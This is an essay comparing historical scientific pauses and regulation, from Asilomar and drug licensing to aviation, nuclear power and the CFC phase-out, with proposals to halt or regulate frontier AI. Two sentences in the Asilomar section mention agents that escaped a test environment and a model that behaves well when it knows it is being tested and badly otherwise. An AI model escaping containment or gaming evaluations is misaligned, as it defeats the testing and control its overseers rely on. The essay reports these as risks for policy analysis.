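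The delay had a downside. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist who later developed important methods for isolating genes, moved his laboratory to New York State because of the dispute, Gizmodo reports. But biotechnology companies soon came to the city, and about 130 now hold permits for biological research there. The head of the city's biosafety committee thinks its clear rules helped attract the first of them. Having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped too.

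### Loosening the rules

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revising within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. But the NIH had included no procedure for revising the guidelines. Hearings, lawsuits and environmental reviews followed, and the rules barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced.

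The version of the guidelines that took effect around the start of 1979 included a procedure for revising them, and the rules loosened quickly after that. In 1980 the NIH relaxed containment for many experiments with the usual strain, which about 80% of studies used. In April 1981 its advisory committee discussed a proposal by two scientists to make the guidelines voluntary. One of the two was David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter. That July the NIH exempted research with the usual strain, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17–3 for a simpler version of the guidelines that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some high schools taught them.

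Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on genetic research in 1977 and 1978, some proposing licences and others a total moratorium until someone had assessed the risk. None became law, partly because scientists lobbied hard against them. A statute might have been much harder to revise than agency guidelines, which suit a field where early fears may prove wrong. But Fredrickson's experience shows that even an agency can get stuck if it does not plan for revision.

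### Why the moratorium held

The field was small, and most of its leaders knew one another. The people asking for restraint were giving up experiments of their own. They asked for little, since the letter covered only a few kinds of experiment and the conference came just seven months later. Nearly all researchers in the United States depended on the same funder, which made the later guidelines hard to defy. Grace points out, though, that nobody enforced the moratorium.

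Financial incentives to keep going were already starting to emerge. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Some European scientists suspected that the Americans were using the pause to protect their lead, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025). Chinese commentators now say much the same about Amodei's plan.

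Compliance with the rules weakened once researchers were competing for a valuable result. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that the laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the resulting bacteria before destroying them. Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by building an artificial insulin gene from chemicals, so it did not need the natural human DNA that required a P4 laboratory. AI companies could similarly respond to a ban on large training runs by making models more capable through methods the ban did not cover.

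### What the scientists left out

Baltimore opened the Asilomar conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who should control the direction of research, but did not invite him. Historians have criticised the conference for this ever since. Scientists with an interest in continuing the work defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, which they were well placed to solve.

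Berg replied that the other dangers were still far off, and that three days were barely enough to discuss the urgent one. That is a fair defence of the narrow agenda, which probably made agreement possible, but a weaker reason to leave the wider questions to the same people afterwards. According to an essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, scientific self-regulation after Asilomar protected researchers' freedom at first but later caused distrust.

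The scientists were also poor judges of their own work. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Grace reports that even Pollack, who raised the first alarm, thought he would probably have explained away his worries if the experiment had been his. An AI company that decides for itself whether its newest model is safe faces the same temptation, with far more money involved.

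In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee decided not to forbid the use of recombinant DNA in developing weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already did. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the convention has no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union had signed the convention and was secretly running a huge weapons programme that included genetic engineering. Asilomar's safeguards were meant for researchers who wanted to avoid accidents, and could not stop a government that wanted dangerous germs.

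### What each side of the AI dispute gets right

People who want to pause AI are right that scientists in many countries once stopped promising work on suspicion alone and had rules within two years. The research also restarted, so Barnett's fear that a temporary halt will become permanent did not come true here, even though the letter set no end date. This was probably because the scientists who had stopped were eager to begin again and already had a meeting planned.

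People who prefer rules to a halt are right that the pause was narrow. Most molecular biology continued, so the pause was more like a ban on a few dangerous uses of AI than a stop to all frontier training. For the next several years, scientists managed the risks mainly through graded containment. However, the case doesn't fully support either side, because the rules themselves included bans. The Asilomar scientists refused to allow some experiments at any level of containment then available, and the NIH kept a list of prohibited experiments.

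The fears of 1974 proved greatly exaggerated. By 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health. This suggests worried experts can be wrong, but it does not prove the pause was a mistake, since a small chance of an epidemic can justify a short delay. The good outcome is also little evidence of whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines organisms escaping once a month, and rules that halve the chance of escape. The rules would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but would only delay disaster by about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation.

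*Trust in Science* (Guttinger, 2017) argues that the Asilomar approach worked because scientists first built a barrier between the laboratory and the world, then studied the risk safely behind it. This succeeds only if the barrier holds and the experiments behind it can reveal the danger. Both conditions are in doubt for AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of a test, and a model, unlike a bacterium, may recognise that it is being tested and behave well inside the barrier but badly outside it.

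### The limit on embryo research

Other pauses and limits in biology have depended on conditions that were mostly present at Asilomar. A British government committee proposed in 1984 that researchers not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. The usual reasoning is that an embryo can still split into twins until about day 14, so it is not yet an individual. Guttinger calls it partly arbitrary to base the limit on twinning. But a limit in days is easy to check, and other countries adopted the same one.

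For decades the 14-day limit on human embryo research barely restricted scientists, because no one could keep an embryo alive in the lab that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit, and pressure to extend it followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of forbidden work, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended a 28-day limit, which would need a new law. A ban on superintelligence could follow the same course, with wide support while the technology is out of reach and much less when a company is close to building it.

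### The funding pause on dangerous viruses

The gain-of-function experiments that worry people most make a germ more dangerous or better at spreading, often to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In October 2014, after accidents with other germs at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked scientists who already had grants to pause theirs.

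The funding pause ended after three years, in December 2017, when the health department began requiring an extra review before it paid for such work. Few projects went through that review because officials interpreted the definition of risky research narrowly. After the Covid-19 pandemic, which some people blamed on a laboratory leak, the government wrote a broader policy, due to start in May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous experiments and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, a deadline they missed.

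So more than a decade after the first funding pause, the US government was again suspending research while it worked out which experiments to allow. The scientists at Asilomar could list the experiments they feared, but virologists still disagree about which changes to a virus count as dangerous, partly because nobody can be sure what a change will do until someone makes it. AI developers similarly struggle to predict what a larger model will be able to do. Funding rules also don't cover privately funded work, and Trump asked in his order for a separate plan to address it.

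### Editing future generations

In 2015 biologists, again including Baltimore, called for a halt to clinical use of heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. Laboratory research could continue as long as nobody implanted an edited embryo. Guttinger doubted that the Asilomar method could work here. Researchers can check whether an edit hit the right gene by studying an embryo in a dish, but they can learn what the edit does only by following a person through a whole life, because mice are not an adequate substitute. Scientists therefore could not finish the safety research without implanting an edited embryo, which they had agreed not to do.

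In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. That year eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium in which countries would promise not to permit making gene-edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. In May 2025 three gene- and cell-therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year start-ups were raising private money to research embryo editing.

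He Jiankui's experiment shows that a scientific consensus can do little to stop one determined person. Still, the harm he could do was limited, because an edited gene passes only from parent to child. A breach of an AI moratorium might be worse if the resulting model could copy itself or somebody stole it.

### Stopping before anyone can start

Mirror bacteria are the closest biological parallel to superintelligence, because the people who warn about them want to prevent something nobody has made yet. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of their mirror images. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

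In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* recommended that nobody create a mirror organism unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to make one. They thought creating one was at least a decade away. Some of them had once hoped to build mirror cells but dropped the idea, much as Berg dropped his experiment. Scientists have since been debating where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules might make longer-lasting drugs, and most scientists want to keep studying them, but developing some components would bring a living mirror cell much closer.

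This is still mostly an agreement among scientists and funders, so it is too early to call it a success. It has been easy to join because almost nobody expects to make money from a whole mirror bacterium. By contrast, AI companies have announced superintelligence as a goal and raised vast sums to pursue it.

### Money, numbers and danger

In all five cases, people could describe the forbidden act fairly briefly, though they argued over exactly what it included. Related research remained allowed, which gave scientists a reason to cooperate. The dangerous and useful parts of frontier AI are harder to separate, since the same training run may make a model better at both medical assistance and hacking.

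Public funders had power over research on recombinant DNA and dangerous viruses because most of the researchers needed their grants, and the NIH was the main source of that money. Private investors pay for frontier AI, and they expect a return. A government could still put pressure on AI companies through licences, chip export controls or its own contracts, but it would be acting against the companies' main funders.

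Only a few companies can train a frontier model, perhaps fewer than the laboratories that could do recombinant DNA work in 1975, so the number of actors is a smaller obstacle to an agreement than it sounds. But those laboratories were competing mainly for discoveries and prizes when they agreed to stop, and the commercial race to produce insulin came later. AI companies would have to agree while already competing commercially, and smaller developers could catch up as methods improved.

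Recombinant DNA also came to seem safer as people learned more about it, so every revision of the rules could give scientists more freedom, and hardly anyone had to enforce a lasting ban. If research on frontier AI finds more danger instead, the rules will have to tighten just as the technology becomes more valuable. None of the biological cases has yet tested whether people would accept that.

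## Medicines, aircraft, nuclear power and technologies held back

The rules on recombinant DNA loosened because the danger came to seem smaller. Medicines and aircraft are a better test of whether governments can regulate a valuable technology without stopping it, because their rules mostly tightened while both industries grew enormously. Nuclear power is a less encouraging example, because strict rules may have nearly halted it without anyone ordering a halt.

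### How drug companies came to need permission

The first national drug law in the United States, passed in 1906, banned false claims on labels but did not require companies to show that their drugs were safe. By 1937, a stronger bill had been stalled in Congress for years. That year, a Tennessee company dissolved a new drug for infections in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and sold the mixture without testing it. More than 100 people died, many of them children, according to the FDA, the US drug regulator. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) credits the deaths with hastening the law that Congress passed in 1938.

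Under that law a company had to send the FDA evidence of safety before it sold a new drug. The agency had at most 180 days to object. If it did nothing, the company could start selling.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women in Europe and elsewhere took for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. An American company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence and had still not approved it when the harm came to light in 1961. The law at the time had therefore kept the drug off the American market, but the company had already given it to some American doctors to try on patients with little supervision.

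Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different problem, expensive new drugs that barely worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) doubts that Congress would have acted without the thalidomide scare. The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the FDA's deadline, so a drug could no longer be approved just because time had run out. Companies also had to submit a plan before testing a drug on people, and the FDA could stop a trial at any point.

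William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, two drug researchers quoted by the Cato Institute (2024), thought that even these rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. Rats and mice, the usual test animals, are much less sensitive to it than humans. Reformers were already working on both laws when disasters persuaded Congress to pass them, and the second law dealt mainly with ineffective drugs rather than dangerous ones. Whether an AI accident leads to good rules will probably depend on which bills are ready when it happens.

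Companies now test drugs on people in three phases. In phase 1, they usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they try it on perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase 3 may involve thousands, and companies typically compare the drug with a placebo without telling doctors or patients who received which. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, note that regulators first wanted these large trials to prove that drugs worked, then expanded them to catch harms that were rare or slow to appear.

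Drug regulators are willing to act on failed tests, a willingness Krueger found missing in AI, and they regularly stop individual drugs without stopping the industry. Their method only partly transfers to AI, because the FDA approves a fixed molecule for stated uses, whereas a frontier model has no particular use and customers connect it to new tools after its release. A phase 1 trial also puts only its volunteers at risk, but a dangerous model could harm outsiders if it escaped the test environment.

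### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced after 1962 without the law, he fitted an equation to the earlier years that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It gave about 41 a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the law. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones, and estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

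Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that this method attributes to the law everything the equation leaves out. Scientists may have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Better toxicology made testing more expensive, and companies might have paid for it even without the law, to protect themselves from lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen.

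Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had the same science and the same scare but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen only as much as the British one, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. Their more careful estimates are that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise. The true effect could be larger, because Britain had also tightened its rules somewhat and British companies developed drugs with the American market in mind.

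FDA officials replied that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. Most independent lists of important drugs also show a decline, and Peltzman's data suggested that fewer than a tenth of new chemical entities were ineffective, before or after 1962. But when the FDA reviewed 3,443 products from 1938 to 1962, it judged 1,051 ineffective. Both findings can be right, because many of the ineffective products were mixtures of older drugs, which Peltzman's main count excludes.

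His 1973 paper also leaves out drug safety, which he covered in a longer study. So the 5–10% figure measures what patients lost by having fewer drugs, minus the money they saved on useless ones, and does not count the injuries the law prevented. That omission matters a good deal for AI, because safety is the main reason for licensing it.

Congress later reduced some of the harm without removing the rules. High testing costs had discouraged companies from developing drugs for rare diseases, so a 1983 law offered tax credits and seven years of protection from similar competitors. By 1998 there were more than five times as many such drugs as in 1979, according to Danzon and Keuffel, while the number of other drugs had less than doubled. Some companies probably relabelled drugs they would have developed anyway. Still, the industry has operated for decades under the kind of licensing that the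 Future of Life Institute wants for AI, and has remained very profitable.

### How flying became safer

The US government began certifying aircraft and pilots in 1926, partly because manufacturers thought the public would not fly without federal rules. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for each new design, for its production system, and for each aircraft it builds. For large airliners, it must show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean a chance of less than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate such figures from component tests and long experience, but nobody can calculate a comparable number for a frontier model.

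A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. Congress made it fully independent in the mid-1970s so that it could criticise the FAA. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. Lawyers cannot use its official report as evidence in a damages suit, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate with investigators.

Aviation also learns from accidents that nearly happen. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the FAA. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe their mistakes, NASA removes their names, and the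 FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report accidental violations. NASA has received about two million reports.

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and his colleague Jan Reig Torra calculated that air passengers worldwide had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying on each flight between 1968 and 1977. From 2018 to 2022, the risk was 1 in 13.7 million, roughly 39 times lower. Jet engines became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and new instruments warned them about the ground and other aircraft. These improvements are hard to separate from regulation, since investigators often recommended a device and regulators then required it.

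Aviation's confidential reporting system looks like one of the easier things for the AI industry to copy. AI engineers see near misses that outsiders do not, and they have reasons similar to pilots' for keeping quiet. But aviation became safe through thousands of crashes that each destroyed at most a few aircraft and left everyone else free to study the wreckage, and a serious AI accident might do wider damage.

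### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. Boeing added software that automatically pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too steeply. The software relied on a single sensor, and the pilots' manual did not mention it. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

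The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do checks on its behalf. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software much more power over the aircraft, but important FAA staff did not learn of the change. A U.S. House committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA had known about safety problems and had not told the agency.

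AI regulators would be under more pressure to delegate than the FAA, because they would depend heavily on the companies' experts. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. They would have the daily access that is useful in the FAA's system, without the conflict of interest at Boeing, where the people with that access worked for the company selling the aircraft.

The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash. That winter it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash and the United States did so two days later. US airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. The halt applied to one product and had a condition for ending it, while the rest of the industry carried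 on, but it should have come after the first crash.

### A near-halt that nobody ordered

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation. For decades a company needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, so it could spend billions on a reactor without knowing whether it would be allowed to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was completed at a cost of about $6 billion but never operated commercially, because state and local officials refused to accept any plan for evacuating the area.

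In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear plants would generate 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, according to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* by AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely effects of advanced AI. No American reactor whose construction began after 1978 produced power until 2023.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts blames a regulatory ratchet, in which rules for nuclear power grow stricter and almost never relax. For example, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, companies had to redesign half-built reactors. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight. It adds that costs had been falling with experience until about 1970, so building fewer reactors also meant fewer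 chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

The timing does not fit this story very well. American companies stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973 and much more slowly afterwards. Companies therefore no longer needed many of the plants they had planned, and they cancelled more than 100 reactors. High interest rates also raised the cost of any project that took ten years to build. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, made up over half of the rise in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision was there to satisfy regulators, so even this detailed breakdown doesn't fully show how much of the rise was due to regulation.

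France had safety rules too, but one state-owned company repeatedly built a few standard designs, and by the 1990s nuclear plants supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity. Strict safety rules therefore do not stop construction by themselves, but they may well do so if they keep changing and apply to many companies with many designs during a slump in demand.

Heninger draws a hopeful conclusion for people who want to stop AI. Someone who heard in 1978 that the country would start no successful new reactor for decades might have expected a war or a police state, but ordinary life continued with less nuclear power. He also argues that advanced research did not simply move abroad. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for instance, follows an American design from the 1960s. Heninger's argument is a fair answer to Barnett, who thought that an indefinite halt to AI would need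 intolerable surveillance.

But coal and gas plants could produce the same electricity, so no country gained a decisive advantage from America's retreat from nuclear power. China is now building more reactors than any other country, which alarms few people in Washington, where a Chinese lead in AI would cause far more alarm. The retreat also led to deaths from coal smoke. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that restricting nuclear power costs $1–10 billion and causes 1,000–10,000 deaths a year. Few of the rule-makers meant to accept those losses, which is a reason to decide openly on a halt to AI development rather than drift into one.

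### Phasing out the chemicals that damage ozone

The Montreal Protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is probably the most successful ban on an established industrial product. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled the contents of spray cans and cleaned electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

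Two years later, in Montreal, two dozen countries signed a treaty to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had an extra ten years and money from a shared fund. Members could not trade in CFCs with non-members, so countries that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. Every member of the UN has since joined. Countries have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals that the treaty covers, and UN scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040 and over Antarctica by the 2060s.

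Many of the substitutes that people often cite to explain this did not exist in 1987, at least at a reasonable price. DuPont, the largest producer, had set aside its search for alternatives around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely, and restarted it in 1986, when they looked likely again. Once the treaty guaranteed a market, companies developed replacements faster than most negotiators had expected, which is partly why the deadlines moved earlier. Some electronics makers found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. The treaty made exceptions for important uses without a good replacement, such as asthma inhalers.

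A halt to frontier AI might likewise push companies towards safer kinds of AI, such as systems that do one job well. The analogy with CFCs is limited, though, because a chemical that cooled a refrigerator without damaging the ozone layer still gave buyers what they wanted, whereas much of what AI customers pay for is the general capability that frightens people.

Cheating was also easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China by sampling the air. Emissions then fell sharply. A secret AI training run would be harder to detect because it releases no distinctive gas that scientists could measure.

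### About 160 roads not taken

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, has argued that the future of AI is already written. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects this sort of fatalism. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has made the most ambitious attempt to test it against history, by collecting cases in which people delayed, abandoned or declined to build a technology. He counted about 160 candidates but warned that many needed much more investigation.

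*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a couple of dozen cases of technologies being held back. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States stopped trying to use the weather as a weapon. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In the early 1990s the US military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing.

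A list like this cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because Maas looked for cases of restraint and did not count the tempting technologies that people built. He replies that cases of restraint are also missing from the historical record, since a weapon that nobody built leaves little more than a footnote. In *No True Scotland*, Maas borrows an illustration from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, builders near modern Peshawar put up wooden towers between 400 and 700 feet tall, which almost nobody remembers because lightning burned them down. But missing records could bias the count in either direction, since they also leave out ideas that people dropped because they were bad.

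Many of the 160 cases may not be examples of restraint. Heavy, slow-charging batteries and cheap petrol seem enough to explain why early electric cars lost to petrol cars, though Maas writes that they lost partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. The physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built, but it is hard to see what military use it would have had. Long-range missiles made nuclear-powered bombers largely redundant. Maas accepts that cost or redundancy explains some of his cases, but argues that fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure were decisive in a few.

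Even where people did object, judging how much their objections mattered takes some care. Suppose a project had an 80% chance of collapsing by itself, and protests raised that to 90%. The protesters deserve credit for 10 percentage points. A reader commenting on *Efficacy of AI activism* points out the mistake of giving them 20 because the project did collapse and its failure now looks certain.

The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the strongest examples of restraint, because the weapons worked and several governments that gave them up could probably have built them. Most of those governments had an ally's protection or faced heavy pressure, and neither Washington nor Beijing has a protector that could offer the same in AI. Maas himself thinks AI will be harder to hold back. Governments found it easiest to drop projects that had one owner and were expected to produce nothing useful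 until they were finished, whereas AI companies can sell each model they develop along the way.

### Cooling the planet

AI Impacts uses a stricter standard than Maas, looking for cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains that researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose promising ones. The three finished studies cover nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Choosing cases this way also favours those where restraint succeeded, so the studies can show how restraint works but not how common it is.

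The geoengineering study concerns spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo. In 2009 they published more than 50. Between 2010 and 2023, opponents stopped both attempts at an outdoor experiment. One of their arguments was that nobody had shown geoengineering was safe, but it is hard to show that without experiments.

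No government would collect the trillions that solar geoengineering could be worth, so holding back is less of a sacrifice than it looks. AI Impacts estimates a large country's net gain at around $10 billion a year, and that country would risk being blamed for every drought that followed. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* also disputes that the need is pressing, arguing that climate change has so far done only marginal damage to human societies. AI Impacts does not find it surprising that nobody has used the technology yet, since it would work within months or years and governments can wait. The lack of research is more surprising, because small experiments were cheap and some scientists badly wanted to do them.

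That restraint has begun to weaken, because a taboo among scientists is less effective once other people take an interest. In 2022 a start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and by 2025 another had raised tens of millions of dollars to develop reflective particles.

### Infecting volunteers to save time

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait for enough of the thousands of volunteers to catch the disease naturally. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials, but researchers ran none until regulators had approved several vaccines.

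AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have made COVID-19 vaccines available two months earlier. It values those two months at $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 American lives by spreading the pandemic's total cost to the United States evenly over 25 months. Comparing monthly deaths before and after vaccines became common gives only about 20,000 lives. Both figures assume that researchers could have finished preparing for the trials by July 2020, about six months after scientists published the virus's genome, but AI Impacts says such preparation normally takes 12 to 18 months and might take 8 at best. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimates a saving of one to eight months.

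Others thought challenge trials were pointless. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2020) argued that with nearly 100,000 new confirmed cases a day worldwide, ordinary trials would have no trouble finding infections. Researchers had run at least 60 challenge trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018, so the method was not banned. AI Impacts describes the technology as slowed rather than fully resisted, which seems right.

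In the United States, ethics boards must approve medical research on people, under a 1974 law that followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. A board gets little credit for approving a trial that saves lives and a lot of blame for approving one that kills somebody. Pfizer and Moderna might have earned billions by moving faster, while the boards had no financial stake. These incentives make boards too cautious in a pandemic, but also hard to rush. The people who checked the 737 MAX for Boeing needed more of that independence from company pressure. An AI regulator with the same incentives would resist such pressure, but would probably block some harmless models too.

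### How the cases compare with AI

AI Impacts says its biggest reason to doubt that its cases show real resistance to temptation is uncertainty over who could have profited. AI companies invest as though they have no such uncertainty about their own product, so the collections of cases are weak evidence for a long halt. Medicines and aircraft are stronger evidence for regulation, because companies badly wanted to sell products that regulators stopped.

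Regulators in those industries, however, could learn from disasters. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single very capable AI system might endanger everyone. If so, rules that worked as well as those on nuclear power would still not be good enough. When comparing AI with these industries, the two sides of the AI dispute disagree most about how far people could recover from an early failure.

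| Case | Number of actors | Visibility of the activity | Speed | Substitutes | Were early failures survivable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Many companies | High, since trials need doctors and patients | About ten years per drug | Older drugs | Yes, though some harmed thousands |
| Aircraft | Few makers of large jets, many airlines | High, and crashes are public | Several years per design | Older aircraft, trains | Yes, for everyone not on board |
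| Nuclear power | Dozens of power companies, few reactor makers | High | Often ten years or more per plant | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Yes, at great local cost |
| CFCs | A few large producers, very many users | Fairly high, since air samples reveal large breaches | Main phase-out in about ten years | Few at first, then plenty | Yes, with decades of recovery |
| Solar geoengineering | One large country could act alone | High at full scale, low for small tests | Effects within months or years | Cutting emissions, adapting to warming | Probably for small tests, unknown at full scale |
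| Human challenge trials | Few vaccine makers, many ethics boards | High | About two months, after long preparation | Ordinary trials | Yes, with the risk mostly on volunteers |
| Frontier AI | A few companies now, more as methods spread | Data centres are visible, but what they compute is not | Months between models | Today's models, specialised systems | So far, but in dispute for more capable systems |

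## Measured effects of regulation and bans on innovation

Peltzman had to use an equation to estimate how many new drugs American companies would have introduced without the 1962 law, and his critics attributed much of the shortfall to other causes. Economists now try to avoid that problem by comparing the people or companies a rule affected with a similar group it did not cover.

### How a natural experiment works

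In a natural experiment, a rule applies to one group but not to a similar one, without any researcher arranging it. Researchers can estimate the rule's effect by comparing how the two groups change. Suppose a country has 100 new software companies a year and its neighbour has 80. The country passes a strict law, and a year later it has 90 and the neighbour has 88. Since the neighbour's number rose by 8, the country could have expected about 108 without the law. The estimated loss is therefore 18 companies, even though the country's number fell by only 10.

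The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. A recession in only one of the countries, or people moving between them, would bias the estimate. Suppose five founders moved to the neighbouring country because of the law. Without them, the neighbour would have had 83 companies, a rise of 3. The law would then have left the home country with 13 fewer companies and the two countries together with 8 fewer, but the comparison would still show a loss of 18. This matters for bans because people often expect them to push research abroad.

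### The costs of ordinary rules

French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines whether these duties affected patenting between 1994 and 2007 at 182,347 firms that had 10 to 100 employees when first observed. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size but dips just below 50 employees, probably because owners who don't want to cross the threshold have less to gain from an invention that would make the firm grow.

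Firms that choose to stay small may differ from others in many ways. Aghion and colleagues therefore also looked at exporters whose foreign markets grew for reasons the firms did not control. Exporters generally filed more patents about two years after this growth, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

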